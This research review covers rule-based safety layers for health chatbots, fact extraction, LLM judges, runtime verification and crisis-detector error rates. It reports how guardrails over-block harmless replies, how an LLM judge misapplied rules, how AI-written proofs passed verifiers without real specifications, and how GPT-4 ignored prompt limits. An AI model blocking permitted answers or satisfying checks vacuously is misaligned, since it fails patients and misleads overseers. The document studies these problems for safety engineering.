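The team also ran all 393,216 valid combinations of facts through the rules. The four crisis signals give 16 combinations, the two four-level grades give another 16, and the reply facts give 384, since a reply that contains a recognised crisis line must also contain a crisis line. The total implies four possible contexts (16 × 16 × 384 × 4). This confirmed that every check can fire, that every combination leads to exactly one outcome, and that a reply passes exactly when no check fires. A rule set that included milligrams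 and hours would have too many combinations to try one by one, so the solver would be hard to replace there.

### Running the layer beside a judge

The layer does not use Z3 when it checks replies. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, answers all sixteen questions about a message and its reply. A text search then overrides the model's answer about 988 and 911, so the model supplies fifteen of the sixteen facts. The rules turn these facts into an outcome and a rule record, which also names the check that decided the outcome and any undetermined facts.

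Under the layer's fail-closed policy, an undetermined crisis signal counts as present, undetermined distress or impairment counts as high, and an undetermined context counts as self-harm. The developers introduced this policy themselves, with no clinical rationale beyond a preference for caution. They later measured its drawbacks and offered the two clinicians alternatives, but both kept the policy.

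The judge was the same Llama model with the same rule text. Each of the 294 test conversations consisted of one message and one reply. Of the messages, 94 were those the clinicians had marked, and the other 200 came from four groups of 50, one of them plainly harmless. The layer and the judge reached the same outcome for 104 conversations, or 35.4%. The judge produced the same outcomes in three identical runs, so the disagreements were systematic. Agreement ranged from 95.2% on the medication check to 42.2% on referral.

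| Measure | Rule layer | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| C1 fired although the reply contained 988 or 911 | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False alarms on C1 | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Misses on C1 | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked in the harmless group | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Outcomes that changed when the model chose words partly by chance | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
| Time per conversation | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

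The first row contains the judge's clearest errors. The rule requires 988 or 911, and all 65 replies contained one of them, but the judge marked 55 as breaking the rule. When the researchers used the same model as a fact extractor, it found a recognised crisis line in 54 of those 55 replies, so it could detect the number but did not apply the rule to it.

The layer's zero in that row was guaranteed, because a text search supplies the fact. The judge never received that fact, so the contrast partly reflects the two designs and not just how each applies a rule. Lyu and colleagues later tried to allow for this by passing the judge's answers on each check through the layer's procedure for choosing an outcome, which raised agreement to 39.1%. Cancelling every C1 alert on a reply with 988 or 911 raised it only to 41.5%. The missing fact therefore explains little of the overall disagreement, though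 it might explain much of the difference in the first row.

Letting the judge give reasons had mixed effects. It still marked C1 as broken for 54 replies that contained a crisis number, and 52 of those verdicts contradicted its own output as a fact extractor. Reasons helped a lot on C4, the check for affirming harmful behaviour. The judge had raised 106 C4 alerts without reasons, and 19 of the 20 that Lyu reviewed were for replies with neither a target nor an affirmation. The number of alerts fell to 35 with reasons, and agreement with the layer on C4 rose from 63.9% to 88.1%, but overall agreement reached only 41.2%.

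The judge raised 23 false alarms in the 81 cases where the clinicians' labels implied no violation of C1, while the layer raised 39. The gap was wider for harmless messages, where the layer blocked 22 of 50 replies and the judge blocked 4. Each missed 2 of 13 violations, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 42%. A service choosing on these figures alone would probably choose the judge, which is also faster and slightly more stable.

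The argument for the layer is that its developers can trace its errors. Each of its 37 changed outcomes resulted from the extractor giving a different answer about a named fact, while there was nothing comparable to inspect for the judge's 30 changes. The researchers used this traceability when a revision of the rules went wrong.

### Replaying the facts to find a fault

After the pilot, the team revised the rules and the extraction prompt, which contains the model's instructions for answering the sixteen questions. They added the self-injury condition, narrowed the definition of an acute spike in distress, and required any evidence of impairment to relate to the person's symptoms or state of mind.

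This mostly helped on the messages that the clinicians had marked. The extractor correctly found no crisis signal in 46 of the 76 messages to which C1 was not relevant, up from 21. It found a signal in 15 of the 18 messages to which C1 was relevant, down from 17. A clinical lead would have to decide whether avoiding 25 false signals justifies missing two more real ones.

The team then tested the revision on 500 health prompts that it had not used to write the rules. The prompts come from a benchmark of over-refusal, the tendency to refuse acceptable requests. They sound risky, but most of a panel of safety models had judged each one harmless. Llama wrote one reply to each prompt, and the team ran the same 500 prompt-reply pairs through the layer before and after the revision. The layer blocked 30 replies (6.0%) before the revision and 80 (16.0%) after it.

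Either the new rules or the new extraction prompt could have caused the rise. Because the layer stores its facts, the researchers could separate the effects of the two changes by applying each version of the rules to each set of facts, without calling the model again.

| Replies blocked, of 500 | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the old prompt | 30 | 29 to 31 (one outcome changed) |
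| Facts from the new prompt | 74 | 80 |

The new rules changed only one outcome when applied to facts extracted with the old prompt. Facts from the new prompt raised the number of blocked replies from 30 to 74, even under the old rules. Extraction therefore accounts for at least 44 of the 50 additional blocks. The rules' effect depends on the facts they receive, since a new condition about self-harm matters only if the extracted facts include self-harm. In the 294 test conversations, that condition changed 5 outcomes with facts from the old prompt and 42 with facts from the new one.

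The stored facts also showed where extraction had failed. In 56 conversations, the narrower definition of acute distress led the model to answer outside the permitted format. A repair step recovered the answers, but acute distress remained undetermined. The fail-closed policy therefore counted it as present, which raised severity to crisis, and C1 blocked all 56 replies. In the other 444 conversations, the layer blocked 24 replies (5.4%), slightly less than the 6.5% blocked in the same conversations before the revision. An engineer could report the problem to the person who maintains the extraction prompt, without changing the clinicians' rules. The judge has no stored facts to replay, so its developers could only have changed the wording and tested it again.

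The blocks were a nuisance even though they could be traced, and the policy also altered most of the replies it did not block. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged. Another 364 received an extra line recommending a professional, 359 of them because distress or impairment was undetermined, which the policy counted as high. The extraction prompt may have caused this too, since it does not specify whether a message with no sign of distress, such as a typical question about vitamins, should count as "none" or "undetermined".

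Lyu and colleagues replayed the same facts under two other policies. If the rules ignored undetermined facts, 471 replies would pass, 5 would receive the extra line and 24 would remain blocked. If every conversation with an undetermined fact went to a person, reviewers would have to read 431 of the 500. The researchers know the cautious policy's drawbacks but have no evidence that it catches a crisis the alternatives would miss. Before choosing a policy, a builder should decide what the extractor must output when a message doesn't mention a fact, because that might remove most of the undetermined facts.

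The researchers conclude that the layer is not ready for users, partly because of its costs. The clinicians did not label individual facts, so nobody knows how often the fifteen extracted facts are right. The results come from one extraction model and one prompt, and the clinicians have not yet decided four of the prompt's questions. The crisis numbers apply only to the United States, and nobody has evaluated the messages that replace blocked replies. No study has tested whether rule records help an outside auditor find errors.

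### Rules over several turns

The layer also checks each message and reply with no memory of the conversation, so it cannot connect what a patient writes now with something from ten minutes earlier. The fail-closed policy doesn't help, since a fact can look certain in one message but be wrong given the rest of the conversation. Without the earlier messages, the layer also cannot identify who is asking about medication quantities, so it treats every such question as a crisis.

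*Temporal Guardrails for LLM Conversations* (2026), by Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund, Moran Omer and Doron Peled, presents TemporalGuard, a system that uses runtime verification, which means checking the record of a running program against a formal rule while the program runs. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, TemporalGuard treats the conversation as a sequence of events, turns each message into simple true-or-false statements, and checks rules about the sequence so far. The rules use past-time linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "previously", "at some point before" and "ever since" to ordinary logic.

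A rule for a medicines chatbot could be: once a patient has mentioned self-harm, no reply may state a dose until a clinician has cleared the conversation. At turn t, let sₜ mean that the patient mentions self-harm, cₜ that a clinician clears the conversation, and dₜ that the draft reply states a dose. The restriction bₜ is then

bₜ = sₜ ∨ (bₜ₋₁ ∧ ¬cₜ),

and a draft breaks the rule when bₜ ∧ dₜ is true. Suppose a patient writes that some nights they hope not to wake up, then changes the subject, and two messages later asks for the highest dose of amlodipine. The first message sets b to true, and nothing afterwards clears it, so the program blocks a draft that states the dose. Another patient who asks the same question without that history gets an answer. The program needs to remember only one value from the previous turn, however long the conversation becomes.

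Rules about the past suit this job because the program can decide them immediately. Temporal logic can also describe the future. Its operator "eventually" makes a statement true if it holds now or in at least one later state (Wayne, 2026, *What TLA+ can and can't check*). If the rule is that the chatbot must eventually give a crisis line, the chatbot has not broken it as long as the conversation continues, and the patient could close the app before getting the line. A usable version needs a limit, such as "within two replies".

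A rule written in ordinary language can be ambiguous. "After a mention of self-harm, the chatbot gives a crisis line" could refer to the same reply, the next one or any later one, and the clinician who wrote it may never have considered the difference. Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, had a language model translate plain requirements into past-time formulas, write the monitoring program and check some of its own output. With this approach, clinicians don't need to write the formulas themselves, but they still have to choose among the readings, ideally by looking at example conversations that each reading would allow or block.

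This logic cannot express some useful rules. *SoK* gives the example of a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window, which requires counting and therefore a richer language. The survey also treats runtime verification as a complement to proof in advance, which is impractical for a whole system that includes a language model.

A temporal rule, like any policy check, works only if the record contains the fields it uses. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules to records of attacks on AI agents, taken from existing security benchmarks. Most of the records lacked approvals, timestamps and changes of state, so the rules could do little more than detect risky types of action, and a keyword list would have produced the same verdicts.

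Errors in fact extraction persist because the extracted facts are stored. If the extractor wrongly records self-harm, the patient gets no dosing information until a clinician steps in. Lyu and colleagues did not measure the drawbacks of their fail-closed policy in longer conversations.

### Cheaper proof and what it leaves open

Proof takes very little work for a small rule set, since Z3 can recheck each revision of the four checks within seconds. But the solver did not examine the text search for 988, the repair step that handled the 56 badly formatted answers or the code that stores the facts, and any of these could contain mistakes. Until recently, few health services could have considered proving such code correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of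 proof. CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years.

Language models have reduced the work that formal software verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

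EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs will exit normally, without crashes or memory errors, on inputs under 64 MB. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. A dose calculator with such a proof could still give the wrong dose every time. To rule out wrong doses, somebody has to formally define the right dose.

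Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often AI-written programs state the conditions a correct result must meet. They studied programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against conditions that the programmer writes. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating such programs, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of its solutions to a standard set of coding problems. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% contained no condition on the result, so the verifier had little to check beyond whether the code was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification, but that figure understates the number of meaningful proofs, because a program can state a sound condition directly in its own code. The earlier method never asked for conditions on the result, and the researchers blame the problem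 on the habit of reporting a single "verified" rate.

A condition on the result may still be the wrong one. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If its specification requires only that the answer be zero or more, a program that always returns 0 passes. In their own system, where every proof had to refer to a separate specification, 11.5% of verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. C1 has a similar weakness. The sentence "There is no point in calling 988" passes the check because it contains the required number, and no proof about the rule would reveal the problem, since the rule works exactly as written.

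Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying what a system should do and choosing the right assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification services, but the clinicians' work also suggests this. A solver can recheck the rules in seconds, but a person had to decide whether self-injury without suicidal intent calls for a crisis line.

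## Measuring errors in turning patients' words into facts

A rule layer's guarantees hold only if the extracted facts are right. To state this exactly, let w be a conversation, F(w) the facts that a careful clinician would find in it, E(w) the facts that the extractor returns, and D the rules, which turn facts into a decision. The patient needs the decision D(F(w)) but gets D(E(w)), and the guarantee is:

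if E(w) = F(w), then D(E(w)) = D(F(w)).

A wrong fact does not always lead to a wrong decision, since many facts make no difference in a given conversation. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, when facts changed between runs of the extractor, the outcome stayed the same in 71.5% of the affected conversations. Still, the decision can differ from the intended one only if at least one fact is wrong, which gives an upper limit:

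P(wrong decision) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ,

where eᵢ is the share of conversations in which fact i is wrong. With fifteen facts, each wrong in 2% of conversations, the limit is 30%. If the errors were independent, about 26% of conversations would contain at least one wrong fact. A builder can lower the limit by improving the extraction or by making the decision depend on fewer facts.

### Where extraction goes wrong

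*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) studied what teenagers typed on their own phones. Its paraphrased examples show several ways to misread a message. In "Not gonna kms, I need to be there for my mom", where "kms" means "kill myself", the writer denies an intention that a keyword search would record. "He told me to kms" describes bullying and does not reveal whether the writer has suicidal thoughts. "I wanted to kms yesterday" is in the past tense, but yesterday is recent enough to matter, while a similar message about a crisis ten years ago might not need an emergency response.

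A system can miss references to suicide written in slang. Teenagers in the study wrote "sewerslidal" for "suicidal", and Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, give "13'ing" as a code for suicide. A system can also make the opposite error and take jokes or exaggeration seriously. These made up about 20% of the suicide-related entries that Bloom and colleagues examined.

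Errors in quantities are harder to notice. For example, a patient taking 5 mg amlodipine tablets might write that they took "two of the fives, twice". If the extractor returns two tablets, the rules receive a dose of 10 mg, which is within the poison-centre limit, when the patient took 20 mg.

Some risks become apparent only across several messages. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks and added five cues related to depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They either put all five cues in the last message or spread them over the conversation. Three mental-health support workers had decided what a good response would be in each of nine scenarios.

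Over more than 7,400 conversations, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard 26–59% of the time when the cues came together and 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met it 68–97% and 59–87% of the time. The study tested whole replies rather than extracted facts, but these models could read the entire conversation, while an extractor that reads one message at a time has less information.

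Better extraction alone would not solve this. If five messages each contain a different mild sign of distress, an extractor could record all five correctly, and a rule that takes the highest severity so far would still return "mild". The rules would need a condition such as "at least three of these five signs have appeared", which past-time temporal logic can express. Human services have made the same mistake. Peart and colleagues cite a Home Office analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

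### Labels for each fact

To test an extractor, clinicians label every fact in a sample of conversations without seeing the extractor's answers, and the developers compare the two sets fact by fact. For suicide risk, the definitions must specify whose risk counts, over what period and how seriously the person means it. Bloom and colleagues' word list flagged 8,247 entries in one group of teenagers, and trained staff judged 4,399 of them (53%) to be suicide-related. Only an estimated 14.5% of those, or roughly 8% of all flagged entries, expressed the writer's own active, current and serious suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A list that looks passable for finding entries about suicide would therefore be a poor way to identify whether the writer is currently suicidal.

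Labeling the final verdict takes less work, since each conversation needs only one label, but it hides errors that don't change the verdict in that conversation. Suppose the extractor records felodipine for a patient who took amlodipine. If the patient is dizzy, the rules give urgent advice either way, so the verdict matches its label. If the next patient has only missed a dose, the same error produces the wrong instruction. Nelson and colleagues found such errors in their crisis filter. Of 898 messages that it flagged as crises, 88 had at least one wrong crisis type, such as abuse or self-harm. Verdict labels also go out of date when clinicians change a rule, while fact labels stay valid until the fact's definition changes.

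*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues) provides clinicians' labels for seven types of crisis, so developers can at least test an extractor on each type. They would need similar labels for the other facts, including "undetermined" for those the conversation doesn't settle.

Someone also has to read the messages the extractor did not flag, because a sample of flagged messages contains no misses. For this reason, Bloom and colleagues had staff label all 171,468 entries from 22 teenagers, and they found 749 that were suicide-related. Even large samples contain few crises. If an extractor catches all n crises in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 5% therefore requires a test with about 60 crises and no misses. If one conversation in 200 is a crisis, clinicians would have to read about 12,000 conversations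 to find 60.

Developers often avoid this work by writing or generating extra crisis messages, but these may be too easy to detect. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a classifier that scored 0.99 on a measure combining misses and false alarms when tested on 1,200 synthetic examples. On a smaller handwritten set of indirect and coded messages, it caught about 89%. Simulated patients may also not follow their instructions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated how openly simulated patients disclosed their risk, and the ratings exactly matched the intended level less than half the time. The labels should therefore come from people who read the finished text rather than from the instructions used to produce it.

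### Rare crises and false alarms

Two figures describe a detector. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of real crises that it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it leaves alone. Neither gives the share of alarms that are real, which also depends on how common crises are:

share of real alarms = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)),

where s is sensitivity, c is specificity and π is the share of conversations that are crises.

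If 50 of 10,000 conversations involve a crisis, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity finds 45 of them and misses 5. It also raises about 498 false alarms among the other 9,950 conversations, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. At 99% specificity, there are about 100 false alarms and 31% of alarms are real. Raising sensitivity to 99% while keeping specificity at 95% would find four or five more crises, but only about 9% of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, specificity would have to exceed 99.5%.

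The rate of 50 in 10,000 is realistic. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, found 557 crises among 102,471 messages to a telehealth service, or about 0.5%. The rate is higher on CLARITY's platform, where about 7% of dialogues are critical. There, about 58% of alarms from the detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be correct.

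It also matters whether an error rate applies to messages or conversations. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that judge each message in the context of earlier ones. With the threshold set to catch 90% of unsafe messages, the larger classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe ones. Their test conversations averaged about 17 user messages. If errors were independent, a conversation of 17 safe messages would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but the share of patients interrupted would still be far higher than 3.1%.

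### What detectors achieve in tests

Nelson and colleagues, whose study later appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested a filter from the health company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages and then on 794 messages from an outside dataset. Farinhas and colleagues, at the company Sword Health, used 1,134 messages from psychologists who played patients. Three other psychologists labelled 3.7% of these messages unsafe. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), by Areias, Botelho and colleagues, adds a second stage to such a classifier, a reasoning step that rechecks each flagged message to separate risk that calls for action from ambiguous remarks. The last column below shows the formula applied to each result, assuming 0.5% of messages involve a crisis.

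| Detector and test data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, own simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 38% |
| Nelson and colleagues, outside dataset | 98.2% | 85.9% | 3% |
| Farinhas and colleagues, larger classifier | 90% | 96.9% | 13% |
| Areias and colleagues, first stage only | 88.8% | 90.0% | 4% |
| Areias and colleagues, both stages | 87.7% | 98.4% | 22% |

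The test data explain much of the result in the first row. Half the messages were crises, and the danger was explicit in 91% of those. The other half were about topics such as appointments, billing and laboratory results, which are easy to tell from a crisis. A mental-health service receives many messages from people who are sad but safe, and specificity fell sharply on the outside data. Nelson and colleagues project that 72% of alarms would be real if 2% of messages were crises, and conclude that people should review the alarms. OpenAI's general moderation model had fewer false alarms on the simulated messages but caught only 42% of the crises.

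The second stage looks worthwhile because, in 10,000 messages with 50 crises, it would cut false alarms from about 995 to about 159 and miss about one more crisis in every 90. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Ash, a mental-health chatbot, where a fast first stage flags anything possibly relevant and a slower language model confirms it.

A larger model or a new prompt does not always improve results. Bloom and colleagues compared their word list with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. Both caught 86% of suicide-related entries, but 57% of the list's alarms were correct, compared with only 36% of the model's. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (2025) tested prompts on 100 transcripts from a German youth helpline. For the low-risk category, instructions alone gave 93% sensitivity and 49% specificity, while adding examples gave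 50% and 92%. Sensitivity and specificity averaged 71% with both prompts, so adding examples changed which errors the model made without reducing them overall.

Tests that cover several dangers are less common. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, surveyed 180 people about past suicidality or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse, and turned their answers into short case descriptions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet identified the right danger in every case. GPT-4's severity ratings matched the person's own in 84% of cases and Claude's in 81%, with the lowest agreement for suicidality. Each description was tidy and concerned one main danger, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the models would handle fragmented conversations. Every description included at least one of the three dangers, so the study could not measure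 false alarms.

The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* finds that chatbots agree adequately with clinical benchmarks when suicide risk is very low or very high, but fail at intermediate levels, where they both overestimate and underestimate it. Another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describes research on real-time detection in deployed consumer chatbots as virtually nonexistent. Builders can't take an error rate from these studies and have to measure one on their own service's conversations.

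### When the extractor cannot tell

The fail-closed policy, which treats an undetermined fact as the worst case, is only one option. Suppose the extractor returns yes for 43 of the 50 crisis conversations, undetermined for 5 and no for 2. Among the other 9,950 conversations, it returns yes for 100, undetermined for 900 and no for 8,950.

| Policy for undetermined facts | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Extra work |
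|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | 48 | 2 | 1,000 | None before the alarm |
| Assume the best | 43 | 7 | 100 | None |
| Ask the patient | 43 to 48 | 2 to 7 | 100 or more | 905 questions |
| Pass to a person | 43 to 48 | 2 to 7 | 100 or more | 905 reviews |

No policy catches the two crises for which the extractor confidently answered no. Assuming the worst catches five more crises than assuming the best but raises 900 more false alarms, so it is the better of the two only if missing a crisis does more than 180 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true when the alarm only adds a crisis number. It is less clear when the alarm ends the conversation, which SonderMind (2026), the operator of a mental-health app, calls a "door-slam" response. The chatbot Ash instead displays a banner with crisis resources after a confirmed alarm and can continue the conversation, for example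 when the patient has mentioned suicide in the distant past.

Asking patients works best for facts they know and have no reason to hide, such as the strength of a tablet. It can also reveal things they would not volunteer. Peart and colleagues cite interviews with 21 women who had experienced domestic abuse, some of whom disclosed it only after somebody noticed something was wrong and asked. But patients may not answer truthfully, and a dizzy patient should get urgent advice before any further questions.

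The system also has to ask for the facts it needs. Vowels and colleagues built a chatbot that switched to a structured risk assessment when a second model detected danger. In 40 simulated conversations, it asked every required question about suicide and self-harm, 95% of those about partner violence and 87% of those about substance misuse. When people said they no longer used a substance, it sometimes skipped the questions about frequency without learning when they had stopped. A program that marked "last use" as undetermined until it had a date would have asked again.

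Passing the conversation to a person suits a service with staff on duty and few undetermined facts. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, this policy would send a reviewer only 42 of the 294 test conversations, but most of the borderline prompts. Reviewers also make mistakes. Peart and colleagues cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental-health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, although some may in fact have been at low risk that day.

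A builder can choose a different policy for each fact. For the patient with the four tablets, the system could ask which drug they were and what strength, and it could treat an unclear answer about self-harm as a yes while a person reads the conversation.

### Does extraction only move the opacity?

The extractor is itself a language model, so for any single error, the rule layer only moves the opacity from the reply to the facts. An auditor can trace a bad decision to a wrongly recorded fact, such as "self-harm: no", but cannot inspect the model to learn why it recorded that fact.

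However, the rule layer replaces one broad question with several narrow ones that people can answer from the text. Whether a reply is good depends on what a clinician values. Peart and colleagues cite a study by Jafari and colleagues in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first and others engagement or cultural context. A question such as "Did the patient name a drug?" leaves far less room for such differences. Narrow questions can also be easier for the model. Llama, for example, found the crisis numbers that it had disregarded when acting as a judge. Some facts need no language model, such as a tablet strength that the patient can choose from a menu.

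How well extraction errors can be measured depends on the fact being extracted. The three psychologists who labelled the MindGuard messages agreed unanimously on 94.4% of them, but nearly all the messages were safe, so high agreement could be expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance agreement as kappa does, was only 0.57. Judgements such as "imminent risk" or "moderate distress" remain partly matters of opinion, and disagreement over the labels limits how accurate an extractor can be shown to be.

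Labels also cover only the facts that somebody thought to list. If the list has no fact for domestic abuse, the extractor can match every label while the rules fail to respond to a patient who describes it. Somebody has to read whole conversations without using the list to find such gaps.

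## Comparing rule-based, hybrid and end-to-end systems with patients

Researchers have to let patients use the systems to learn whether one kind gives better answers or helps patients recover faster, because error rates on stored conversations don't show this. Few researchers have tested two architectures side by side, and in most existing comparisons the systems differ in more than their architecture.

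### What a fair comparison holds constant

Suppose a hospital wants to compare a hybrid system with an end-to-end model for answering patients' questions about missed doses. It must give both systems the same task, including the same freedom to ask the patient questions, and the same data, since a system that can read the drug's leaflet has an advantage over one that can't. Both should use the same underlying language model, so that a difference between models isn't mistaken for a difference between architectures. The same patients should use both systems, or the hospital should assign patients to them at random. The hospital must score the replies against reference answers that neither system helped to produce, and it must treat refusals and vague answers alike. If staff read and correct one system's replies, they must do the same for the other.

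Comparing systems that use the same model shows what the rules add. Lyu and colleagues kept the model the same when they compared a rule layer with a language-model judge, but they used stored conversations. A hospital choosing between two finished products may care only about which works better. It can compare products that use different models, but it should not then attribute the result to the rules.

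### Twenty patients asking about salt

People with heart failure have to limit their salt. For *Conversational Assistants to support Heart Failure Patients*, Tayal, Salunke and colleagues (2025) built two spoken assistants that tell patients how much salt a food contains. Twenty African American patients tried both in their hospital rooms, in random order, and asked each about the same foods. Both assistants used the same speech software and US government food database.

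One assistant is a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system. Its interpreter builds on T5, a language model from 2020, and the team trained it on dialogues made from templates. It extracts the food, cooking method, type, weight and unit. Rules then find the food in the database and scale its salt content to the weight, so for two pounds they multiply the value for 100 g by about nine. The system then fills in a template to reply. The other assistant is GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, with the database attached as a file and prompted to behave as much like the hybrid as possible. The assistants therefore differ in their underlying model as well as their architecture.

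| Measure | Neurosymbolic system | GPT-4 system |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 84% | 62% |
| Correct salt value | 37% | 24% |
| Weight understood | 29 of 85 | 59 of 64 |
| Unit understood | 27 of 87 | 59 of 64 |
| Average words per reply | 14.5 | 54.5 |
| Patients who preferred it | 11 | 9 |

A task counted as completed if the system gave a salt value, whether right or wrong. If the completion and accuracy percentages refer to the same questions, the neurosymbolic system gave a wrong value for 47% of them and the GPT-4 system for 38%. When the neurosymbolic system gave a value, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 39% for the GPT-4 system. These figures are approximate because the accuracy percentages leave out speech-recognition errors, but they suggest that the neurosymbolic system did better mainly because it answered more often. Neither system was accurate enough for patients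 to rely on.

The hybrid answered more often partly because it assumed a weight of 100 g if it still had none after asking up to twice. Suppose a soup contains 300 mg of salt per 100 g, and the patient eats a 400 g bowl. The system would report 300 mg, or 15% of the 2,000 mg daily limit that the team used, when the bowl contains 1,200 mg, or 60%. This answer counts as a completed task, but it is right only if the portion weighs about 100 g. Underestimating a portion is more dangerous than overestimating it for someone limiting salt, so a fail-closed policy would assume a large portion.

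The definition of completion also disadvantaged GPT-4. About 10% of its salt values were descriptions such as "high", which the researchers did not count. Yet a patient may only need to know that a food is high in salt.

The accuracy figures also favour the hybrid because the answer key was produced in almost the same way as the hybrid's answers. The database has many entries for similar foods, and patients seldom describe a food precisely enough to single one out. The hybrid takes the first entry that contains all the required keywords, and Tayal and colleagues scored both systems against the first entry that matched the patient's description. Suppose two entries for grilled chicken fit equally well, one with 70 mg per 100 g and the other with 350 mg. The hybrid picks the first and scores a point, but if GPT-4 picks the second, it scores nothing. Tayal and colleagues chose this method for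 consistency, because they could not tell which data GPT-4 had used. A fairer key would accept any entry that fits the description, or use a dietitian's independent identification of the food.

GPT-4 understood quantities far better than the hybrid system did. Patients described amounts in "spoonfuls" and "forkfuls", and one said a hot dog was the size of a cellphone. All five of GPT-4's errors on weight came from speech recognition. Excluding speech recognition errors, the hybrid still got 38 of 67 weights wrong.

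However, GPT-4 often did not follow its instructions. Its turns averaged more than the 40-word limit, and about 7% of them contained several questions. It also mentioned the database in 38.5% of its utterances, which the prompt prohibited. It asked one patient about the colour of a bell pepper, which does not affect salt content.

The patients' preferences are not very informative. Thirteen of the 20 preferred the system they had used first, though with so few people this could easily be chance. Those who chose the hybrid liked its short, direct answers, and those who chose GPT-4 liked its clearer questions and fuller explanations.

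A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the rules. The team tested its T5-based system with and without the rules for lookup and arithmetic, keeping the underlying model the same. With a training set of 1,000, the rules raised the share of cases in which every value was right from 58.5% to 85.2%. However, the dialogues were generated from templates, so they were much tidier than a patient's speech.

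### Pooled trials of therapy chatbots

Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, pooled 15 studies of chatbots for depression and anxiety from 2020 to 2025. Nine studies tested rule-based chatbots and six tested chatbots built on language models. Thirteen of the 15 were randomised trials. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference in improvement between the chatbot group and the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. I² estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance.

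| Symptom and type of chatbot | Studies | g (95% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, rule-based | 8 | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0% |
| Depression, language model | 3 | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0% |
| Anxiety, rule-based | 8 | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 28.6% |
| Anxiety, language model | 5 | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) | 83.7% |

Only the effect of rule-based chatbots on depression is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that rules work better. Both estimates for language models are larger, and their intervals are wide mainly because there are so few studies. When Du and colleagues compared the two types, rule-based chatbots came out 0.10 lower for depression (interval −0.75 to 0.57) and 0.53 lower for anxiety (−1.31 to 0.26). Both intervals include zero, so either type could be better.

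The comparison is also indirect, because none of the 15 studies tested one type of chatbot against the other. They compared a chatbot with no treatment, reading material or human care. Three of the five language-model studies of anxiety used human care, which is harder to outperform than no treatment, while the rule-based studies mostly used no treatment or reading material.

The high I² for anxiety is unsurprising because the five studies differed so much. Two involved patients awaiting surgery, one involved breastfeeding mothers, one compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline, and the Therabot trial included people with generalised anxiety disorder. Calming someone before surgery is a different task from treating a long-standing disorder. The I² of 0% for language models and depression is no more informative, since three studies are too few to reveal much variation.

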